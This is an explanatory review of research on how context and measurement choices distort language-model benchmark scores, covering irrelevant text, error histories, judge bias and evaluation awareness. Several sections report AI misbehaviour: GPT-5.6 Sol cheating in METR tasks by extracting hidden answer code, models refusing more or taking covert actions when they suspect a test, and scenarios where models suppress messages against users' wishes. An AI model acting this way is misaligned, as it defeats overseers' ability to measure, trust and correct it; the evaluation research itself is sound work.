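An evaluator can change the text around an item while keeping the model and the item fixed. Most benchmarks present every item in a fresh context. But users often ask a question late in a long conversation, and agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) often reach one after reading pages of files and search results. If this extra text changes which items a model solves, a score from fresh contexts can be a poor guide to performance in use, even when the average stays the same.

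### Meaningless text before the question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words, such as "grfogdm" and "wzkco", before benchmark questions. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and on 190 from GPQA Diamond. Each model attempted each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts twice each. The models either did not reason before answering or used their lowest reasoning setting.

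For item i, let Δᵢ be the success rate with the text minus the success rate without it. The study defines two measures for N items:

Instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Worst-tail Degradation = −(average Δᵢ among the 10% of items with the lowest Δᵢ)

Instability counts gains and losses alike, while Worst-tail Degradation measures how far the worst-affected tenth fell. The table gives some results in percentage points, corrected for noise.

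| Model | Benchmark | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | GPQA Diamond | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SimpleQA | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

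GPT-5.5's average moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, but its worst-affected tenth fell by 4 to 12 points. Gains and losses cancel most clearly for GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro. Before the noise correction, Instability is the sum of the average gain and the average loss, and the average change is their difference. GPT-4.1's uncorrected Instability was 6.5 and its average change was zero, so gains and losses each came to about 3.25 points. In the last two rows, by contrast, the average itself moved by several points, so an evaluator would have noticed the change.

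Both measures tend to be above zero even when the text has no effect, so they need a noise correction. If an item always has a 50% chance of passing, its pass rates in two sets of 20 trials will differ by about 13 points on average. Worst-tail Degradation also selects the items whose scores fell most by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this *noise floor* with a bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from existing data. For each item, they drew a pretend "without text" group and pretend "with text" groups from the 20 trials without the text, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. They computed both measures from these groups, repeated the procedure 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the original results. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, the worst tenth of items appeared to fall by 28.9 points, but the noise floor was 16.8.

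Subtracting the whole noise floor probably removes too much. On an item with a large true change, chance is about as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it, so it adds little on average. Zhang and colleagues also ran a split-sample analysis, using half of the trials to find the worst tenth and the other half to measure its decline. This gave a larger decline than the subtraction in 31 of the 32 model-benchmark pairs. For Mistral on GPQA Diamond, the decline was 62 points (95% interval 40 to 75).

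The researchers found a similar pattern in a test without sampling noise. For models they could run themselves, they read the probability of the correct option directly instead of sampling answers. With 1,000 tokens of invented words, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 12B fell by only 0.1 points on average on MMLU, while its worst tenth fell by 40.7 points.

Instability can also hide effects, because each Δᵢ averages over ten different texts. If five texts raised an item's pass probability by 20 points and the other five lowered it by 20, the item would count as stable. Two trials per text are too few to detect these opposite effects on a single item.

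### Which items change?

The affected items differed almost entirely from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' item changes averaged 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Two models' lists of their 50 most degraded items would typically share about eight, compared with about five for random lists.

Noisy measurements also push correlations towards zero, so Zhang and colleagues checked how well each model's changes repeated between random halves of its trials. On MMLU-Pro these correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.87, high enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. The argument is weaker on GPQA Diamond, where the correlation between halves was 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.32 for DeepSeek. Between those two models, a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as about 0.12.

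An evaluator therefore can't compile a list of context-sensitive questions on one model and use it for another. Other models' judgments of whether a question was ambiguous didn't predict its change either. A model's own uncertainty about a question without the text somewhat predicted the size of the change, but not its direction.

Even ten tokens of invented words had some effect. GPT-5.4's worst-tail figure kept rising as the text grew from 10 to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Longer text also affected different items. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Testing with short irrelevant text is therefore a poor way to predict which items will fail after long text.

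Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. Instructing GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its Instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its Worst-tail Degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Its accuracy rose only from 78% to 81%, so a ceiling effect can explain little of the improvement. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low helped greatly, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce Worst-tail Degradation further. High effort largely eliminated the calculation errors, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

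### Errors in the model's own history

In a long task, the context also contains the model's earlier answers, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those mistakes cause new ones. The models were given a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word in it a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would take 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

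The researchers scored each turn relative to the model's previous total. If the total should be 40 but the model has written 50, and the next number is 7, 57 counts as correct. Carrying an old mistake forward doesn't by itself lower later scores. Accuracy per turn still declined as the task went on, which could be due either to the longer context or to the errors in it.

Errors accumulate as the context grows, so comparing turns that follow many errors with turns that follow few would not separate these explanations. The traditional measure of post-error slowing in people has the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues instead replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The context was about equally long for every share, so differences in accuracy between shares showed the effect of the errors. When the history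 had no errors, any decline in accuracy since turn 1 showed the effect of length.

Both effects were present. With error-free histories, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell consistently, even in the very large models. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely continuations, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

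Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary models asked to reason step by step still became less accurate when the history contained more errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but that works only in tasks where older turns no longer matter.

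Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something resembling self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the results with planted errors, because an agent that repeats a failed action may be influenced by its history or may be facing the same difficulty again.

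### Separating the parts of a long task

A single accuracy score per turn can also combine abilities that respond differently to context. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row without reasoning. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code, added two numbers and reported whether the code had appeared before. Serval scored each part separately in 20 runs.

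Without added text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% per step. The rate of first errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second half.

That rise came partly from a change in the mix of tasks. Codes repeated after 150 or 300 steps could occur only late in a run, and the model missed many of them. It missed codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps about as often in the first half (7 of 120) as in the second (4 of 100). The rest of the rise came from false alarms on new codes, which went from 1 in the first half (3,860 steps) to 39 in the second (3,740 steps). These false alarms could be due to the length of the context or to the number of codes already seen, and the design doesn't separate the two.

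Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. The count was wrong in all 20 runs with the block and in none without it. The error rate for copying and adding was 0.75 times the rate without the block, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.2. A block that listed the codes already seen reduced recognition errors to about a quarter, but the count was wrong in every run with that block too. Whether added context helps or harms therefore depends on which part of the task the evaluator scores.

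The first version of Serval's scoring hid some of this because it gave each line only one error label and checked the count before the copying and adding. Once the count was wrong, the scoring labeled every later line "counter" and did not record copying or adding errors on those lines. Serval replaced this method after an outside review.

In another test, Serval changed the model's own count once, to 10 above the true value. The error persisted in all 20 runs. When an exact reminder of the true count preceded every later record, the model returned to the right value within two steps. This persistence differs from self-conditioning because a model that writes 112 after a planted 111 has added correctly. Sinha and colleagues would score that turn as a success, while Serval counts it as an error because the true value is 102. A real system would need a reliable source for the reminders, which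 the experimenter supplied here. The results come from one small model and a count that only ever rises by one.

### Earlier yes-or-no judgments

Evaluators often use one model to judge another's work, and putting many items through a single conversation saves money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect later ones. Twelve models judged 63 items, deciding whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They judged each item ten times on its own and ten times after each of 12 histories. The histories contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

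The *bias score* is a target answer's share of responses with the history minus its share without the history. The target is "no" after mostly negative and balanced histories and "yes" after mostly positive ones. The mean scores for these histories were −11, −10 and +5 points, and the reported overall shift of about 5 points is their average. Temkit describes the shift as a general move towards "no". But under the formula as written, all three scores indicate a move towards "yes", averaging 9 points. The reported average is smaller because the scores have opposite signs and partly cancel. The direction and overall size of the shift are therefore uncertain.

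About 7% of the replies contained no clear yes or no, and this share differed between histories. Cohen's *d*, the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, had an overall magnitude of 0.17. The magnitude could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on whether the unclear replies would have been yes or no.

Temkit also sorted each combination of model and item by the entropy of its ten answers without history. The effect size was 0.36 for the most uncertain combinations and 0.15 for those that gave the same answer all ten times. The claim that uncertain items are about twice as susceptible is based on these effect sizes. The difference is larger in percentage points, 13.5 against 4.1, because the shifts also varied more among the uncertain combinations.

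The sorting and the bias scores used the same baseline trials. Each fully tested model received 8,190 requests, which equals 63 items × 13 conditions × 10 trials, so there was only one set of ten answers per item without history. Suppose a model answers "no" to an item 90% of the time, with or without history. It has a 35% chance of answering "no" all ten times in the baseline. The item would then count as certain and appear to shift 10 points towards "yes" in later trials. If the baseline contains only seven "no" answers, the item counts as uncertain and appears to shift 20 points towards "no". These errors cancel out only if the items are suitably balanced, so they could enlarge or shrink the reported difference.

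All 12 bias scores for an item also share the same baseline error. The 432 scores in the most uncertain group come from as few as 36 combinations of model and item, so the comparison is less precise than it would be with 432 independent scores. Temkit reports a correlation of 0.47 between entropy and the absolute size of the shift, but noise alone would produce a positive correlation. With ten trials on each side, an item at 50% shows an average absolute difference of about 18 points even when there is no effect, while an item that always gets the same answer shows none. It remains plausible that uncertain judgments are easier to shift, but these data don't establish by how much.

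Five earlier judgments had about the same effect as 50. The content of the context mattered more than the number of judgments. In a follow-up on code review, replacing 50 balanced judgments with 50 factual questions and answers reduced the shift in two small models, from 30 to 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Earlier judgments evidently have an effect beyond that of context length.

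### Emotional wording

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested a much shorter addition, a single sentence such as "I feel like crying over this mess." They placed sentences expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger before questions from six benchmarks. The average changes in score were mostly small. The changes varied more on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

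The researchers conclude that small averages often reflect gains and losses that cancel out. But each model answered each item only once per condition, at temperature zero, and the paper gives no error bars for the differences. A change in wording will flip some answers on borderline items even if the emotion has no effect.

The GSM8K shifts can be roughly compared with chance variation. The benchmark's standard test set has 1,319 problems. If placing a sentence before the question changed whether the answer was correct on 3% of them, in either direction at random, the standard error of the difference in scores would be about 0.5 points, and 95% of differences would lie within about 0.9 points of zero. For DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, all 18 shifts were smaller than half a point. The fourth model, gpt-oss, lost 1.8 points with anger, 1.6 with surprise and 1.3 with fear. Those drops look larger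 than noise, though they are the three largest of 24 comparisons. The other benchmarks' results appear only in charts, so the wider spread on SocialIQA can't be checked this way.

Zhao and colleagues offer a second argument that the variation is real. They trained a small network, EmotionRL, to choose an emotion for each question, using results on separate training questions. On five benchmarks it did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions. However, a network that always picked the best emotion for a given benchmark could also beat that average, even if emotion affected every question in the benchmark the same way. A better comparison would be with the single emotion that did best on the training questions. If choosing by question beat that emotion by more than chance would explain, that would be evidence of an interaction between emotion and question.

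### From single questions to conversations

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the invented words with a more realistic history, in which GPT-5.4 had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. Of the four kinds of irrelevant context they tried, this one produced the highest Instability on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The items it affected overlapped only partly with those affected by the other kinds, and the average correlation between kinds on MMLU-Pro was 0.37. Invented words can therefore show that a model is sensitive to context, but they are a poor substitute for real conversations with users.

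In tests with real sequences of answers, a change in the mix of items can again look like an effect of context. Temkit had three models judge 21 items in one conversation, with their own answers as the history. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes this to the growing history, but "no" was the correct answer for the later items anyway. When good and bad items alternated, the share of "no" answers showed no significant trend over the conversation.

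Even when the items are the same, an average over conversations can fall for different reasons. Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore divide multi-turn performance into best-case ability, which is how well a model does when a conversation goes well, and unreliability, which is how much its results vary between conversations about the same task. Suppose a model scores between 80 and 90 on a task when it receives all the instructions at once, and between 40 and 88 when they arrive over several turns. Its best result has hardly changed, but the gap between its best and worst has grown from 10 points to 48. According to Serval, Laban and colleagues found that models do not recover after going wrong in a conversation, which would produce this kind of pattern.

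Separating best-case performance from unreliability is less informative when each conversation either succeeds or fails. An evaluator might take the 90th percentile of many repeated results as the best case and subtract the 10th percentile to measure unreliability. Any item with a pass probability between 10% and 90% would then score 100 on both measures. A fall in pass probability from 85% to 15% would change neither score, while a fall from 95% to 85% would raise unreliability from 0 to 100. For pass/fail tasks, the change in each item's pass probability is the more useful measure.

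## Does a difference between states show that the state caused it?

An evaluator can choose the context of each trial, but a state such as long reasoning or suspicion of a test usually arises on its own. Suppose a model solves 50% of the items it reasons about at length and 90% of those it reasons about briefly. The long reasoning may have led to mistakes, or hard items may have caused both the long reasoning and the mistakes, in which case difficulty *confounds* the comparison. When the evaluator compares two prompts, one prompt may also make the model reason at length on more items, so that the long-reasoning trials under the two prompts contain different mixes of easy and hard items.

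### A gain that no item shows

Suppose half the items are easy, with a pass probability of 90%, and half are hard, with a pass probability of 50%. Neither the prompt nor the length of the reasoning changes these probabilities. Under prompt A, the model reasons at length on the hard items only. Under prompt B, it also does so on three fifths of the easy ones. With 100 items and one trial per item under each prompt, the expected results are:

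| | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 25 of 50 (50%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 70 of 100 |
| Prompt B | 52 of 80 (65%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70 of 100 |

Among the long-reasoning trials, B scores 15 points higher than A only because B added 30 easy items to that group, so the difference doesn't show that B makes long reasoning more effective. Long reasoning also appears to lower accuracy by 40 points under A and by 25 under B, although it has no effect. The overall scores are a reason to doubt that B's gain is real, because a real gain in one group with no loss in the other would have raised B's overall score.

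Moving items between groups can even make both groups look better. Suppose a third of the items have a pass probability of 90%, a third 70% and a third 50%. If prompt A produces long reasoning only on the hardest third, its long trials average 50% and its short ones 80%. If prompt B also produces long reasoning on the middle third, the averages are 60% and 90%. Both averages are 10 points higher under B, but the overall score is 70% under either prompt.

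This mistake is called *post-treatment conditioning* because the evaluator splits the trials by something measured after the treatment, here the length of the reasoning. Assigning the prompts at random doesn't prevent it. In both examples, comparing the prompts item by item would show no change.

### Assigning the length of the reasoning

The evaluator can avoid the problem by setting the amount of reasoning. In a letter-counting test, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gave six models the same five items, 100 times each without reasoning and 100 times each at a high reasoning setting. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%. The analysis used the Mantel–Haenszel approach, grouping results by item instead of ability level. Each item was compared only with itself, so difficulty could not explain the gain.

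*Don't Overthink it* found that shorter attempts at a question were more often correct. This does not necessarily contradict the letter-counting result, because the paper compared attempts that happened to turn out long or short, and an attempt may become long because it is going badly. The letter-counting test compared two settings that the researchers chose. It had only five items, so it provides little evidence about other tasks, and two of the six models could not improve because they already scored 100% without reasoning.

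Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, randomly assigned five reasoning lengths, from none to unlimited. Seven models answered 45 items five times at each length, giving 7,875 responses. On items without a well-defined basis for the answer, such as one-off forecasts and ethical dilemmas, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). Control items with definite answers showed no such loss. Bogdan preregistered assigned length as the main comparison because the number of steps a model writes depends partly on how the attempt goes. When he used the number of steps written instead, the pattern reversed.

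Random assignment supports the claim that reasoning length affected the scores. It gives less support to Bogdan's explanation that uncertainty about the reliability of one's own evidence makes long reasoning harmful. Researchers can't randomly assign that uncertainty to items, and ethical dilemmas differ from control items in many other ways. For example, accuracy on an open-ended dilemma depends heavily on how the researcher scores it.

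### Keeping only some outcomes

Allowing GPT-4o to abstain raised its accuracy because some questions dropped out of the score. A common measure of social bias, the share of *answered* questions to which the model gives a stereotyped answer, has the same weakness. According to *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), this share is misleading when training changes which questions the model answers. Better error bars don't fix this, because the mix of answered questions would differ even with unlimited data.

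Dropping the wrong answers can also create a link between two unrelated properties. To test whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer, researchers may alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines what happens when they keep only trials that the model originally got right. Suppose the model relies on its written reasoning in half of all trials and, independently, has a shortcut to the answer in half of them. It answers correctly if at least one of these is true. Out of 100 trials, 25 have both, 25 have only the reasoning, 25 have only the shortcut and 25 have neither.

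Keeping only the correct answers removes the last 25 trials. Among the rest, the model has a shortcut in all 25 trials where it doesn't rely on the reasoning, but in only 25 of the 50 where it does. Reliance on reasoning now appears linked to having no shortcut, although the two were independent before this selection. Comparing only items of equal difficulty doesn't remove the link, because the selection creates it. Difficulty adds a separate distortion, since correct trials come mostly from easy items and the model may react differently to altered reasoning on those. The paper derives the shortcut problem mathematically but could not test it on its main data, where it detected no shortcut use.

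### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems independently, had to decide what to do with trials in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In June 2026, METR reported that Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

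| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

A single task shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts it ten times, passes by cheating in six attempts, and solves it honestly in two of the other four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those six attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If cheating had been impossible, the model could have solved the task in none of those six attempts, all of them, or any number in between, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

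METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. The result, 11.3 hours, measures how long a task Sol completes within the rules when it is free to break them. This can understate what Sol could do honestly, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. Counting cheating as success measures how long a task Sol can get marked as passed by any means. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* translates the resulting 270 hours into nearly seven weeks of full-time work, but much of that may reflect skill at finding flaws in the test.

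The 71-hour estimate describes performance in the runs where METR detected no cheating. It reflects Sol's honest ability only if Sol, without cheating, would have succeeded in the discarded runs about as often as it did in the remaining runs on similar tasks. If Sol tends to cheat when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes likely failures and raises the estimate. Discarding them also removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

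METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The result depends heavily on which runs METR detects as cheating and how it counts them, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, but this comparison is also unreliable because counting cheating as failure lowers the score most for the models that cheat most. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Directly measuring what Sol can do without cheating would require closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again.

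### Runs that mention a test

In the METR case, a *propensity* (what a model tends to do) distorted the measurement of a *capability* (what it can do). *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that its input is part of a test, could have a similar effect. Most research on it has examined propensities, especially whether models refuse harmful requests. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, its refusal rate on a benchmark will overstate its refusal rate with real users.

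In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026), researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute used a second language model to find runs in which the tested model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. This happened in about 3–6% of runs, and models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs than in the others. Even if the awareness caused the whole difference, it would raise the average refusal rate by at most 0.06 × 18 = 1.1 points. Awareness that the models didn't mention could add to this.

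The effect may be much larger on prompts that often arouse suspicion. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests that they had selected for producing the most awareness of being tested. They divided the runs by what the model wrote about a test. In some runs, the model suggested that the user was testing its capabilities, such as its ability to follow complex instructions. In others, it suggested that the user was testing its safety, such as its willingness to refuse.

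| Test mentioned in the reasoning | Runs | Refusal rate, all runs pooled | Refusal rate, averaged over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| Of capabilities | 2,863 | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| Of safety | 3,008 | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Of both | 1,982 | 54.1% | 59.0% |
| Unspecified | 1,103 | 77.2% | 69.8% |

Overall, runs that mention a test refuse about 62% of the time, 27 points more often than runs that don't. The difference is 8 points for runs that mention a capability test and 45 points for runs that mention a safety test. The refusal rate can therefore change with the mix of these two groups, even if the overall rate of evaluation awareness stays the same.

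The last column gives each prompt equal weight, however many of its runs fall into a category. This reduces the difference between runs that mention a safety test and runs that mention no test from 45 to 35 points. So part of the pooled difference came from prompts that provoke both suspicion and refusal. The correction is only approximate, because six of the 55 prompts had no runs that mentioned only a safety test.

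Even a comparison within a single prompt can mislead. Suppose 30% of the runs on one prompt begin by noting that the request is dangerous. Of these runs, 90% end in refusal and 50% mention a test, compared with 30% and 10% of the other runs. Within each group, runs that mention a test refuse as often as runs that don't. Yet across both groups, runs that mention a test refuse 71% of the time and the rest 42%, because the early remark about danger makes both the mention and the refusal more likely.

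The following designs each remove some of the alternative explanations:

| Design | Explanation it removes | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare trials of the same item | Some items are harder or more suspicious than others | Did something earlier in the run produce both the state and the result? |
| Assign the context at random | Trials with and without the context differed in other ways | Which state did the context change? |
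| Change the state and compare with a matched control | Any disturbance of that kind would have had the same effect | Does the state have the same effect when it arises naturally? |
| Measure the state before applying the condition | The condition changed which trials are in the group | Does the state itself alter the condition's effect, or something that goes with it? |

The way an evaluator collects runs can also introduce selection effects. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used software in which one model plays the user and the surroundings for the model under test. The first model can rewind the conversation and try a different approach, and it often does so when the model under test refuses or mentions a test. If the model under test mentions a test in the first version of a conversation but not in the second, the rate of awareness is 0% counting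 only the last version, 100% counting any version and 50% averaging the two. Souly and colleagues therefore measure all three. Counting only the last version shows how well the software can avoid suspicion, but it understates how often suspicion arises.

### Adding and removing thoughts

To test whether the kind of awareness affects behaviour, Zhuang and Aranguri edited the model's reasoning. For each of 52 prompts, they took a run that had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence with a short statement about being tested, and sampled 50 continuations. Because none of the original runs mentioned a test, the inserted sentence could not have affected which runs were compared. They tried five statements about capabilities, six about safety, and a neutral one, "The user is testing me."

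The neutral statement is a matched control. Replacing any sentence may disturb the reasoning, but this affects both versions, so a difference between them must come from the wording. In the main comparison, compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between a statement about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse, which is strong evidence that the kind of test matters. But the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to its results section, the safety statements raised compliance. According to its discussion, the capability statements led to fewer refusals, which is what one would expect from the runs with spontaneous mentions.

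Removing a thought from a model's reasoning is harder than adding one. Zhuang and Aranguri also took runs in which Qwen3-32B had mentioned a test, cut them off just before that sentence and sampled new continuations. In 66% of these, the model mentioned the same kind of test again, apparently because the prompt and the earlier reasoning led it to the thought anyway. Cutting the sentence therefore often failed to remove the state, so an unchanged refusal rate would have shown little about whether the state mattered. Aranguri and Bloom had more success with another model, Kimi K2.5, in which the sentence itself appeared to drive the change in behaviour.

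*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises several studies of other models, which also disagree. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, inserted or removed reasoning about evaluation, and this changed how often models took covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits in open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

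Both results can be right, because the studies used different models and measured different behaviour. A removed thought may return in one model but not in another. The average effect across statements could also be small because some raise compliance and others lower it. Neither study by itself shows how much evaluation awareness changes a particular benchmark score, since that also depends on how often the model has the thought unprompted.

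### Steering awareness

Researchers can also steer a model's activations towards or away from evaluation awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, did this in several open models and found significant changes in safety behaviour. The effects differed between models in both direction and size, so an average over models could hide them.

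Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared steering with ordinary variation between prompts. They derived a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. A prompt's position along this direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was no higher than the best result from random directions. Yet in the models they steered, pushing the activations towards the evaluation side raised the score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0–3 scale.

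An intervention can thus show that a state can produce a behaviour even if ordinary changes in that state explain little of it. The low correlation is not conclusive, because at least 93.9% of each model's ordinary responses scored 0, which left little variation to predict. Strong steering also damaged some outputs. Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at certain strengths and layers. The averages exclude those settings, so the results describe only settings at which the model could still answer.

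Steering also needs a matched control, such as steering with the same strength in an unrelated direction. Zhuang and Aranguri cite work by Read and colleagues (2026) in which unrelated directions could suppress evaluation awareness as effectively as directions designed to do so. In such a case, a change in behaviour might come from the general disturbance to the model. The direction may also represent something other than evaluation awareness. According to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, linear probes for evaluation awareness respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. Steering along the direction found by such a probe might change how the model reacts to multiple-choice formatting.

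Splitting the steered runs by awareness repeats the mistake in the example of prompts A and B. Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B towards evaluation awareness. Among runs that mentioned a test, the share that referred only to capabilities rose from 28.9% to 57.0%, and the share that referred only to safety fell from 43.9% to 19.4%. Steering may have changed what the model referred to in runs that would have mentioned a test anyway, or it may have added runs that would not otherwise have mentioned one. The researchers say they cannot distinguish these possibilities and call the result associational.

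The difference in compliance between the two kinds of awareness also depended on steering. It was 32 points without steering, 46 with steering towards awareness and 24 with steering away from it. But these figures come from 52, 55 and 40 prompts respectively. Steering away from awareness sometimes eliminated it in all runs of a prompt, which removed that prompt from the comparison.

### Awareness that goes unmentioned

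A model can recognise a test without writing that it does. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use Python type hints (optional labels for the kind of data in a program) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled passages of the models' reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. Recognising a test could clearly affect these models' behaviour without their writing about it, though they had been deliberately trained to behave differently in tests.

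Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't therefore puts some aware runs in the wrong group, which usually makes the measured difference too small. This misclassification also makes trends hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports UK AISI results for two Claude models in which two measures moved in opposite directions. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but detection of tests when researchers asked the models afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. The second measure doesn't establish that awareness during the runs increased, because a model may recognise a test only once someone asks about it.

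Souly and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Without extended reasoning, a preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the Opus preview did slightly better than Sonnet when asked to distinguish test conversations from real ones. A lower rate of mentions is weak evidence that a model is less able to recognise tests.

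The evaluator's instructions can also affect the rate. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it tested on scenarios designed to tempt them into misconduct. The more capable models that did state awareness stopped doing so when the researchers removed instructions for the models to reflect on their own thinking. Two evaluations that use different instructions may therefore produce different rates for the same model.

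### Changing the situation at random

Because a model's beliefs are hard to set directly, researchers often vary the situation instead. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would not approve of, such as suppressing a message. They varied 12 features independently and at random, including whether the model faced replacement, whether people would review its actions and how much irrelevant material it received. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models.

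Random assignment means that other features of the scenario can't explain the effect of, say, a threat of replacement. The largest effects came from giving the AI model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, and instructing it about misconduct or independence. The design measures the effect of the text but doesn't show what the AI model believed. A sentence that implies human review may fail to convince it, or may make it suspect a test. The main statistical model adds up the features' effects on the log-odds without interaction terms. If a threat mattered only when nobody was watching, the analysis would need an interaction term to show it.

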